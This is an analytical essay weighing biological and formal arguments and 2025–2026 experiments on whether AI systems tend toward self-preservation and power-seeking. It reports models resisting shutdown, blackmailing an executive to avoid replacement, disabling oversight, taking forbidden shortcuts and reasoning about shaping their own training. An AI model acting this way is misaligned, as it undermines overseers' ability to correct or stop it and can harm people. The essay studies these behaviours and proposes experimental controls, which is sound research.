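The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that AI systems have no reason to want to take over the world. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and intelligence evolved as another aid to survival, like horns or claws. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun added that intelligence does not always go with dominance, even in animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

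The elephants are good evidence that intelligence does not lead to a desire to dominate. They are weaker evidence about self-preservation, since female elephants avoid danger and look for food just as males do.

Defenders of the drive claim reply that it never relied on instinct. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it works out that it would play no more chess. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave the same answer in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people give it. Bostrom shares Zador and LeCun's premise that intelligence can serve any goal. Zador and LeCun's argument gives a good reason to think that AI systems have not inherited an animal's fear of death,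 but a system might still avoid shutdown as one step in a plan.

Two other scientists objected to Hinton's argument in the same article. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that people who go to fetch coffee don't start by accumulating all the resources in the world. That is a fair objection to the most extreme forms of the drive claim, but people fetching coffee do protect themselves along the way, for example by looking before they cross the road. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a living body, which must constantly maintain itself or fall apart. He may be right about caring, but a program could keep itself running as part of a plan without caring about anything.

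### Does selection act on AI systems?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve because they meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, developers copy some more than others, and new systems keep features of old ones. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out his reasoning and reply to it.

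Hendrycks then argued that natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Cooperation evolves in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who return favours. He doubted that these circumstances would exist between people and far more capable machines. He expected competition to push companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective AI agents, which he thought would be deceptive and seek power.

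Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or did not breed from them. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore needs the narrower premise that selection among AI systems is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which traits to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this selection is closer to domestication, which they define as human control over reproduction. Developers decide which systems to release and which to abandon. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems from scratch, whereas most organisms inherit their traits from one or two parents and change in small steps.

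Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time over many generations.

Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition need not make selection blind. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded safety. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it can fail in many more ways and its developers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft.

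An intelligent system might also realise what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with selfish aims to hide must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain how the selfishness evolved. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address the claim about AI drives, which they set aside. According to that claim, a system has a reason to conceal any goal its developers would remove, even if the goal has nothing to do with the system itself.

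Even blind selection does not always favour self-preservation. Salmon and redback spiders die in the course of breeding because this leaves more copies of their genes. If people make the most copies of the AI models they find most helpful, selection favours helpfulness. A running copy's resistance to shutdown would then matter to selection only if it affected how many more copies people make.

### Breeders and open ecosystems

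The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the feral case may be close. Their 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They warn that in ecosystem scenarios even very simple programs evolve to cheat and deceive. For example, in Tierra, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

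They also doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control cows. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have grown far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program evaluates only moves on the board, not whether it will be switched off. The example shows that skill at one task doesn't bring a drive to survive, but it doesn't show what a more general ability to plan would bring.

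Müller and his co-authors also point out that many people now copy and modify openly available models for their own purposes. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred crops and dogs without any central plan. He thinks this variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up with the same selfish traits. That is reasonable unless some traits help with nearly all of those aims, as proponents of the drive claim believe self-preservation and acquiring resources do.

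The exchange continued in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no such failure. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dangerous dog can harm far fewer people than a widely used AI system could.

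Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They accept that this is not yet evolution, which also requires the copies to differ in heritable ways and compete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators have no agreed way to measure whether a system has become able to evolve. Until regulators have one, the two sides can agree about the danger of ecosystem scenarios and still disagree about how near those scenarios are.

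### A model of AI systems that design their successors

AI systems already help to design new ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what would happen if each program designed its own successors. The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and a successor may have little in common with its parent. People act as breeders in this model. They can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its successors receive, and this amount is the program's fitness.

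A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, X's line is larger, 3 to 2. After two, Y's line leads 4 to 3, and after ten, 1,024 to 3. Harris calls a line's long-run growth rate its lineage exponent, which is 1 for X and 2 for Y.

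Selection favours programs that design good successors, but there may be no such programs. If every program designs only a slightly worse version of itself, fitness falls forever. Harris proved what happens under several further assumptions, which involve a fixed probability above zero.

| Assumption | What happens to fitness |
|---|---|
| None | It may rise, fluctuate or fall towards zero |
| Each program has at least a chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself | Its long-run geometric average stays at or above η times the highest reachable fitness, but it may keep fluctuating |
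| Each program has at least a chance η of producing a "locked" copy, which is equally fit and only ever copies itself, and fitness has an upper limit | The population's mean approaches the highest reachable fitness |
| The same locked copies, but no upper limit on fitness | The mean reaches ever higher peaks, but many programs may still have low fitness at any time |

Locked copies work because they let the fittest type breed true, which the animals with one A and one a could not do. If a locked line with a fitness of 2 and a line with a fitness of 1.8 start out in equal numbers, the first will outnumber the second by nearly 200 to 1 after 50 generations.

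Harris also considered what happens if programs gain fitness both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumed that the two contributions add together and that successors acquire them independently. With locked copies and an upper limit, both rise to their maximum. If capability can contribute at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 4, the population approaches 14. The result depends on those assumptions, and deception might not spread if it made programs worse at their work or if evaluators often caught it. Harris suggested judging programs by automated tests instead of human opinion. Programs would then gain nothing by fooling people, though they might still exploit flaws in the tests.

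In Harris's model, people control reproduction throughout and still breed deceptive programs, which supports Boudry and Friederich's warning that domesticated systems may not be safe. The model doesn't directly support the drive claim, because its programs receive computing power from people and have no way to seize it or to resist being switched off. Harris also leaves out communication between programs and any strategic response to what people do.

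### One overriding goal or many values?

Survival and resources could be useful to AI systems even if they never undergo natural selection. Boudry disputes this in an essay for Human Progress, arguing that evolved creatures have goals that persist from one situation to the next, whereas a program's goals are narrow and conditional. A chess program doesn't resist being switched off, even when it is about to win. Developers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and that people can change at any time, perhaps with a rule against resisting shutdown.

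Omohundro could accept much of this, because the drives he described are only defaults, and a rule against resisting shutdown might counteract them. The remaining dispute is whether developers can reliably give a system the goals they intend, and biology can't settle that. Boudry also observes that language models do nothing until someone asks them to. That describes a chatbot better than an AI agent carrying out a long plan, which makes many choices after the initial request.

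Boudry calls the honeybee's fatal sting and the male mantis that the female eats after mating "well-understood exceptions" to the rule that evolved creatures try to stay alive. Not all such exceptions are well understood, however, because the deaths of octopuses and the brown widow's somersault still lack a well-tested explanation.

The exceptions matter more to the argument than Boudry allows. They show that even for organisms, survival is only a means, and that selection stops favouring it when it no longer leads to more gene copies. Under the drive claim, survival is also a means, so we should expect exceptions there too. A program has little reason to protect itself if another copy will finish its task, as Bostrom recognised.

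Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a single overriding goal is a poor model of intelligence. Evolution gave organisms many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, each of which stands in for natural selection in certain situations. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Hunger, fear and concern for others often conflict, and nothing in the animal combines them into one score. Heylighen thinks these conflicts keep behaviour flexible and prevent extremes.

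Heylighen adds that no agent could pursue a single goal by working out the consequences of every option. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. An intelligent system has to ignore nearly all its options, and its values help it decide which ones to consider. Language models avoid the problem by choosing steps that would be plausible in human writing. A model asked to increase paperclip production will not suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible answer.

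The point about many values fits the record in biology. Models in which animals maximise only energy often failed because animals also have to avoid danger. Similarly, an AI system with several goals might seek resources without sacrificing all its other goals to get them, as people do with money. But an animal with many motives can still behave as if it maximised a single quantity. The digger wasps of New Hampshire behaved as a model based on fitness predicted, although wasps do not calculate their fitness.

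The chess calculation is less convincing. Chess programs pursue a single goal better than any human player without examining every sequence of moves. The real world is far more open than a chessboard, as Heylighen says, but a system can predict that being switched off would end its work without listing every possible obstacle. Plausible steps can also be harmful. People in books and news reports lie, hoard and fight to stay alive, so a model trained on such texts may rate these steps as plausible too. Boudry accepts that language models can imitate deception well enough that trusting them with a bank account is risky.

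### How training differs from selection

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, which live or die, and mutations arise whether or not they would help. Training instead usually adjusts a single model. A language model predicts the next word in a text, and an algorithm strengthens the connections that led to good predictions and weakens those that led to bad ones. Later, people's judgements of its answers guide the adjustments. Heylighen notes that this resembles evolution in one respect: success makes a response more common.

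In *The Resource Frame*, published in AI Prospects, the technologist Eric Drexler emphasises that AI systems lack the evolutionary history that made survival fundamental to animals. Every living animal descends from ancestors that stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation was a precondition for all their other abilities. In machine learning, selection acts on a model's parameters, its architecture and the training procedure. Training would therefore favour a tendency to avoid shutdown only if that tendency improved the results that training rewards. It could do so if interruptions spoiled a task and the system could prevent them.

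Several differences between evolution and AI development could make drives either less or more likely than the comparison with animals suggests.

| Difference | Why drives may be less likely in AI | Why drives may be more likely in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Developers can look for a dangerous tendency and remove it before it does harm | A system that plans can see the use of resources even if no earlier system gained from them |
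| Speed | Developers can retrain or withdraw a model within weeks or months | Programs can copy themselves quickly and pass on what they have learned |
| Designers' intent | Developers select for helpfulness and obedience | They also select for ability and persistence, and may reward deception by mistake |
| Human text | Models learn people's moral judgements and ordinary limits | Models also learn how people deceive, compete and cling to life |

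In its announcement of the evolvable AI paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stresses that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. The resulting speed helps whoever directs the changes, which could be the developers or the systems themselves.

### The same inference, with less evidence

Whether or not selection acts on AI systems, people who predict their behaviour from what would be useful to them face the same difficulty as optimality modellers in biology. To predict that a system will resist shutdown, one has to know whether it considers resisting, what its training rewarded, and what it would lose by resisting. Without that kind of detail, biologists have at best predicted the direction of an effect, such as that animals stay longer at a patch of food when the next one is further away.

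People who deny that AI systems will have drives need evidence too. Zador and LeCun ruled out instinct as a source of a survival drive, but planning and human text could also produce one. When a language model in an experiment acts to avoid replacement, observers can explain the behavior as self-preservation or as role-play. As with Barash's bluebirds, both explanations may fit until someone runs the right control.

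Biologists can also check an explanation against many lineages that evolved a trait separately. AI systems have no comparable record, because the leading models are only a few years old and their developers borrow one another's methods and train on much of the same text. Ten models that behave alike, like ten closely related species that share a trait, may therefore count as little more than one piece of evidence.

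AI researchers have an advantage over biologists in that they can train a model again with a single thing changed. Unlike Pere Alberch, who could only imagine his breeding experiment, they can train one copy of a model with rewards for finishing tasks and another without them, then compare how the two respond to an interruption.

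## What would it take to confirm that AI systems have convergent drives?

Researchers would have to decide which claim the result could confirm before comparing how two copies of a model respond to an interruption. Orzack and Sober's three claims about selection can be adapted to an AI system that avoids shutdown or takes extra resources: an incentive played some role in the behaviour, was an important cause of it, or is enough by itself to predict it. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would help achieve one of its goals.

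| Version of the drive claim | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization: certain means would help with most goals | Nothing about behaviour, since this could be true even if no system acted on it |
| Omohundro's drives: tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them | The incentive is an important cause in systems that nobody has trained to resist it |
| Goal Pursuit: many agents are likely to pursue those means | The incentive is an important cause in many systems with different goals |
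| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity | The incentive comes close to being sufficient, because it outweighs whatever else the systems value |

Neither Orzack and Sober nor Thorstad, who named three of the versions, proposed this matching. Showing that an incentive played some role would not be enough to confirm any of the last three versions.

Omohundro's version is also hard to refute. Resistance to shutdown would support it, but a system that doesn't resist may still have the drive, because its developers may have counteracted it. A fair test would compare the same model before and after its developers trained it to accept correction.

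### A theorem with one cause in it

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical argument for the drive claim. In its model, an agent moves between a limited number of states and knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent is optimal, meaning it always follows a plan that earns the most reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

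Suppose a robot can either shut down or go through a one-way door into a hallway with three rooms, where it must choose one room and stay there. Its only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. The rewards for shutdown and the three rooms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in any of 24 possible orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, so the robot should go through the door in the other 18.

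Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. They take any reward function, reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many reward functions favour the action that leads to more options as favour the one that leads to fewer. In many settings with a permanent shutdown state, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding it. With 99 rooms instead of three, 99 per cent of the orders would favour avoiding shutdown.

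They define the power of a state as roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best result the agent can get from there. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. The hallway has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers, because the agent can choose among three outcomes from there. An agent can have power in this sense without making anyone else worse off.

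Like the censored models that Orzack and Sober described, this model contains a single cause. It leaves out how the agent came to have its rewards, what it can't observe, and the mistakes it makes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and that developers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. They also give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will gather resources at the expense of others.

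One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. An agent might want to stay on so it can save whales.

Another objection concerns the counting. Suppose the shutdown state were replaced by Dreamland, Thorstad's name for nine connected rooms where the robot can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. Nine of the 12 places where the robot could end up would then be in Dreamland, so 75 per cent of the orders would send it there permanently. If that prediction is sound, developers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If the prediction is unsound because any sensible agent would see that the nine rooms are much the same, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

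Thorstad's last objection is that reassigned rewards may have nothing to do with how an agent behaves. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap those numbers on paper, but that doesn't show that this person could easily have become a robber. To predict what trained systems will do, we need to know which reward functions training tends to produce, much as a biologist needs to know which variants mutation supplies. This seems to me the hardest of the three objections to answer, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it when they wrote that their result describes what to expect without prior information.

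*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that does not count reward functions. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Developers might be able to build agents that care about both. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked.

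### Random desires and weak biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, some can be more likely to be chosen than others, but the differences may be small. In one illustration, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent, compared with a third each for an agent with no bias. Gallow also proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

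Gallow finds three biases: toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward acts that allow more choices later. The bias toward keeping present desires supports one item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no similar bias toward survival, resources, better cognition or better technology. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

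The robot in the hallway had a much stronger bias because it cared only about where it ended up. Gallow's agent may also care about how it got there, for example about the time it spent away from calculating digits of pi. That is more realistic, but Gallow also assumes, less realistically, that the agent's values are drawn at random, so how much it values one outcome is unrelated to how much it values a similar one. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips would presumably be fairly pleased with 999. If agents value similar outcomes similarly, resources could be useful more often than Gallow's model implies.

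The drive claim makes only rough predictions, but its best defence is that these are a good reason to take precautions before anyone has confirmed it. Tarsney (2025) writes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". Tarsney concedes that the claim predicts less about agents that also value things for their own sake, but argues that they might still choose powerful positions more often than not. Tarsney's argument gives no evidence that the chance is as high as 50 per cent, and Tarsney notes that the more interesting question is what agents would do when an attempt to gain power would probably fail and failure would leave them much worse off.

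### The experiments of 2025

In 2025 Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, they tested 13 models, and the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to zero, o3's to 2 per cent, and Grok 4's only to 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the instruction covered shutdowns that interrupted a task, and 2 per cent when it took priority over everything else.

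Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had instructions both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and might have thought the first mattered more. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, this news should have made them resist more.

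*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports an opposite result from Palisade, whose models resisted more when they learned they would never run again. Both findings may be correct, since the prompts differed in several ways. To find out whether permanence matters, researchers would have to change only that detail of the prompt.

In Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", also from 2025, researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Several models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to pursue their goals. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not eliminate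 it.

Chin also describes earlier tests of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deception by AI systems. o1 tried to disable its oversight in about 5 per cent of tests when the researchers strongly urged it to pursue a goal, and in less than 1 per cent when they did not. Apollo was testing whether o1 was capable of this behaviour, so neither figure estimates how often it would happen in ordinary use.

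### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Ambiguous instructions or role-play could explain these results. An executive with a secret and a five o'clock deadline could come from one of the stories about rebellious machines in a model's training text, so the model may be acting out such a story. To test for role-play, researchers could offer the same incentive in an ordinary setting, or train one copy of the model without those stories.

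Chin reports two findings that bear on whether the blackmail was role-play. First, Anthropic's Claude blackmailed the executive more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. This counts against its knowingly playing along with a fiction, though the reasoning could be part of the performance. Second, after Anthropic trained Claude in 2026 on its safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, the blackmail rate in its test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Later Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. The drop after training shows that text can change the behaviour, but not that text caused it in the first place. Omohundro would also expect the rate to fall when developers counteract a drive.

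A third explanation is habit. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, often rewards models for finishing maths and programming tasks, so they may learn to get past any interruption, whether or not this is useful at the time. The fourth explanation is that the system has an actual incentive to stay on, because doing so helps with its task.

Researchers can test whether a behaviour is a habit or depends on an incentive by making the behaviour useless. A habit should persist, at least for a while, and behaviour that depends on an incentive should stop. Neither of the 2025 studies of many models focused on this control, which is as basic as the one missing from Barash's bluebird experiment.

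### Ten models and a useless shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a version of this test in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven simulated office tasks, such as keeping a service running despite a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis before a computer's scheduled shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's funds. They ran each model on each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

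The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Google models accounted for 57 of these. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the number of cases in each set of 210 runs, some calculated from the percentages.

| What the researchers changed | Cases before | Cases after |
|---|---|---|
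| They blocked the official procedure | 4 | 37 |
| They permitted the shortcut | 4 | 17 |
| They made the policy on the shortcut vague | 4 | 14 |
| They described success as critical | 4 | 4 |
| They added talk of survival to the critical stakes | 4 | 3 |
| They made a permitted shortcut useless | 17 | 1 |

The increase under a vague policy suggests that ambiguity explains some of the behaviour. But when the researchers blocked the official procedure, the models took the shortcut 37 times even though the policy clearly forbade it. Dramatic language made almost no difference, which is evidence against role-play as an explanation, at least in these unexciting settings. The fall from 17 cases to one is good evidence that the shortcut's usefulness mattered and that the models were not simply taking any shortcut they found.

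However, the models had permission to take the shortcut in that last comparison, and it is sensible to choose a useful option over a useless one. To show that usefulness leads models to disobey, researchers would need to compare useful and useless shortcuts that are both forbidden. The test with the blocked procedure comes closest to this. A review of the transcripts confirmed 83 cases in which the model took the shortcut for the sake of the task, and in 74 of them it had tried the official procedure first.

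An incentive therefore seems to have played some role, and it may have been an important cause for the two Gemini models. But it was far from sufficient, since the models declined the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs even when it was the only way to finish. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and that they found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

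### Replacing oneself and protecting others

Another 2026 experiment used a control that Gould and Lewontin would have approved of. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), a model was sometimes cast as the software in use and sometimes as the proposed replacement. The researchers inferred a bias if the model exaggerated the costs of switching when it was the software in use but dismissed the same costs when it was the replacement.

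A model that was just cautious about upgrades would object equally in both roles, so the swap rules out caution. It does not rule out role-play, because a model playing a threatened machine would also change its arguments when its role changed. The swap also does not establish an incentive unless the model has some task that its replacement would do worse.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises two other findings. In 2023 questionnaires, models trained more on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This suggests that models learn the preference in training, though answering a question is different from acting. In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues studied cases in which models acted to preserve a different model. Unless the other model was helping with the task, an incentive to keep oneself running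 can't explain this, and habits or ideas picked up from human text seem likelier.

### A case that nobody prompted

In all these experiments, researchers created the conflict they wanted to study. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes an observation from October 2026 that nobody was looking for. While reading transcripts of routine tests, Højmark and Newman, who both work at Apollo Research, noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its own training. For instance, when deciding what to do, it took into account that a bad action might earn a reward and so become more likely in future. The tasks did not mention training or future models.

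This resembles protecting one's goals from change, one of the three biases that Gallow found. In the examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals it thought its developers wanted it to have. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, behaving well during training so that those goals would not be changed.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning about future models grew out of a habit of working out what training rewards. OpenAI has described a similar habit in its own models. By the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, they sometimes reasoned about tests and rewards at such length that researchers could not easily tell whether the models thought they were being tested. Højmark and Newman recommend studying models throughout training. If reasoning about rewards regularly appeared first and reasoning about future models grew out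 of it, that would support their guess. They report that the behaviour is occasional but give no rate, so the case shows that such reasoning can arise without prompting, but not how common it is.

The table sets out which explanations remain for each result.

| Result | Main controls so far | Explanations still open | Control that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's maths problems | Clearer instructions, which removed most or all of the resistance | Ambiguity, habit | Make staying on useless for the task |
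| Anthropic's fictional firm | An instruction not to blackmail; later, training on different stories | Role-play, habit, incentive | Offer the same incentive in an undramatic setting |
| Seven office tasks | Usefulness, permission, clarity and stakes, each varied separately | Incentive, or a habit of doing whatever finishes a task | Make a forbidden shortcut useless |
| Replacement decisions | Swapped roles | Role-play, habit, incentive | Vary whether the replacement would do the job better |
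| GLM-5.3's reasoning | None, as this was an observation | Habit, role-play, incentive | Compare versions saved at different points in training |

### What a good test would look like

A better test would begin with a numerical prediction. Suppose an agent has 40 maths problems left when it receives a clear request to shut down. If it resists and succeeds, it will finish all 40, but if it resists and fails, it will lose ten completed answers. With a probability *p* of success, resisting is worth 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*) problems, which is more than zero when *p* is above 20 per cent. An agent whose only goal was to solve the problems should resist above that point and comply below it.

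Most agents will also care about following instructions, and researchers could measure how much in separate tasks. If an agent will typically give up 20 problems to avoid breaking an instruction, it should resist only when 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*) is more than 20, which means when *p* is above 60 per cent. Nonacs and Dill similarly measured how much each food was worth to an ant colony before predicting which one the ants would choose. The researchers should also announce in advance how far from 60 per cent the result can be before they count the prediction as a failure. A model that resisted more often as *p* rose, but did not switch near 60 per cent, would support the claim that the incentive is important, but not the claim that it is sufficient.

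The test should include cases in which staying on doesn't help the system achieve its goal, or even prevents it from doing so, because a system that resists shutdown only to achieve its goal should then allow it.

| Explanation | No one else will finish the task | Another copy will finish it | Staying on would ruin the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Habit of pushing past interruptions | Resists | Resists | Resists |
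| Role-play | Resists if the story is dramatic | Resists if the story is dramatic | Resists if the story is dramatic |

A system that valued survival for its own sake would also resist in all three cases. That might be just as dangerous, but it would not be the drive that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

To support a claim about convergence, researchers would also have to vary the goal. A model that avoids shutdown to finish maths problems may have learned something specific to that task. Researchers could give the same model 50 different goals, including some that shutting down would help achieve, and test whether one method predicts its behaviour for nearly all of them.

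Researchers should report results for each model separately. In the office tasks, the average rate was 5.1 per cent, but the two Gemini models took the shortcut about 17 per cent of the time and two other models never took it. Each model also needs enough runs. If a model takes a shortcut 20 per cent of the time, three runs will include no shortcuts about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Even if 168 similar runs included none, the true rate could still be nearly 2 per cent, which could mean many incidents in a system that millions of people use.

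Finally, the tasks should be a fair sample of what agents do. Three of the seven office tasks produced 85 per cent of the cases, so a different choice of tasks could have given a much higher or lower rate. Biologists have no list of traits to sample at random, but companies that run AI agents could keep records of the tasks people give them. Researchers could sample from those records and add an interruption or a shortage to each task. Realistic tasks would also make it harder for a model to recognise the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model had done so in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, though a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.
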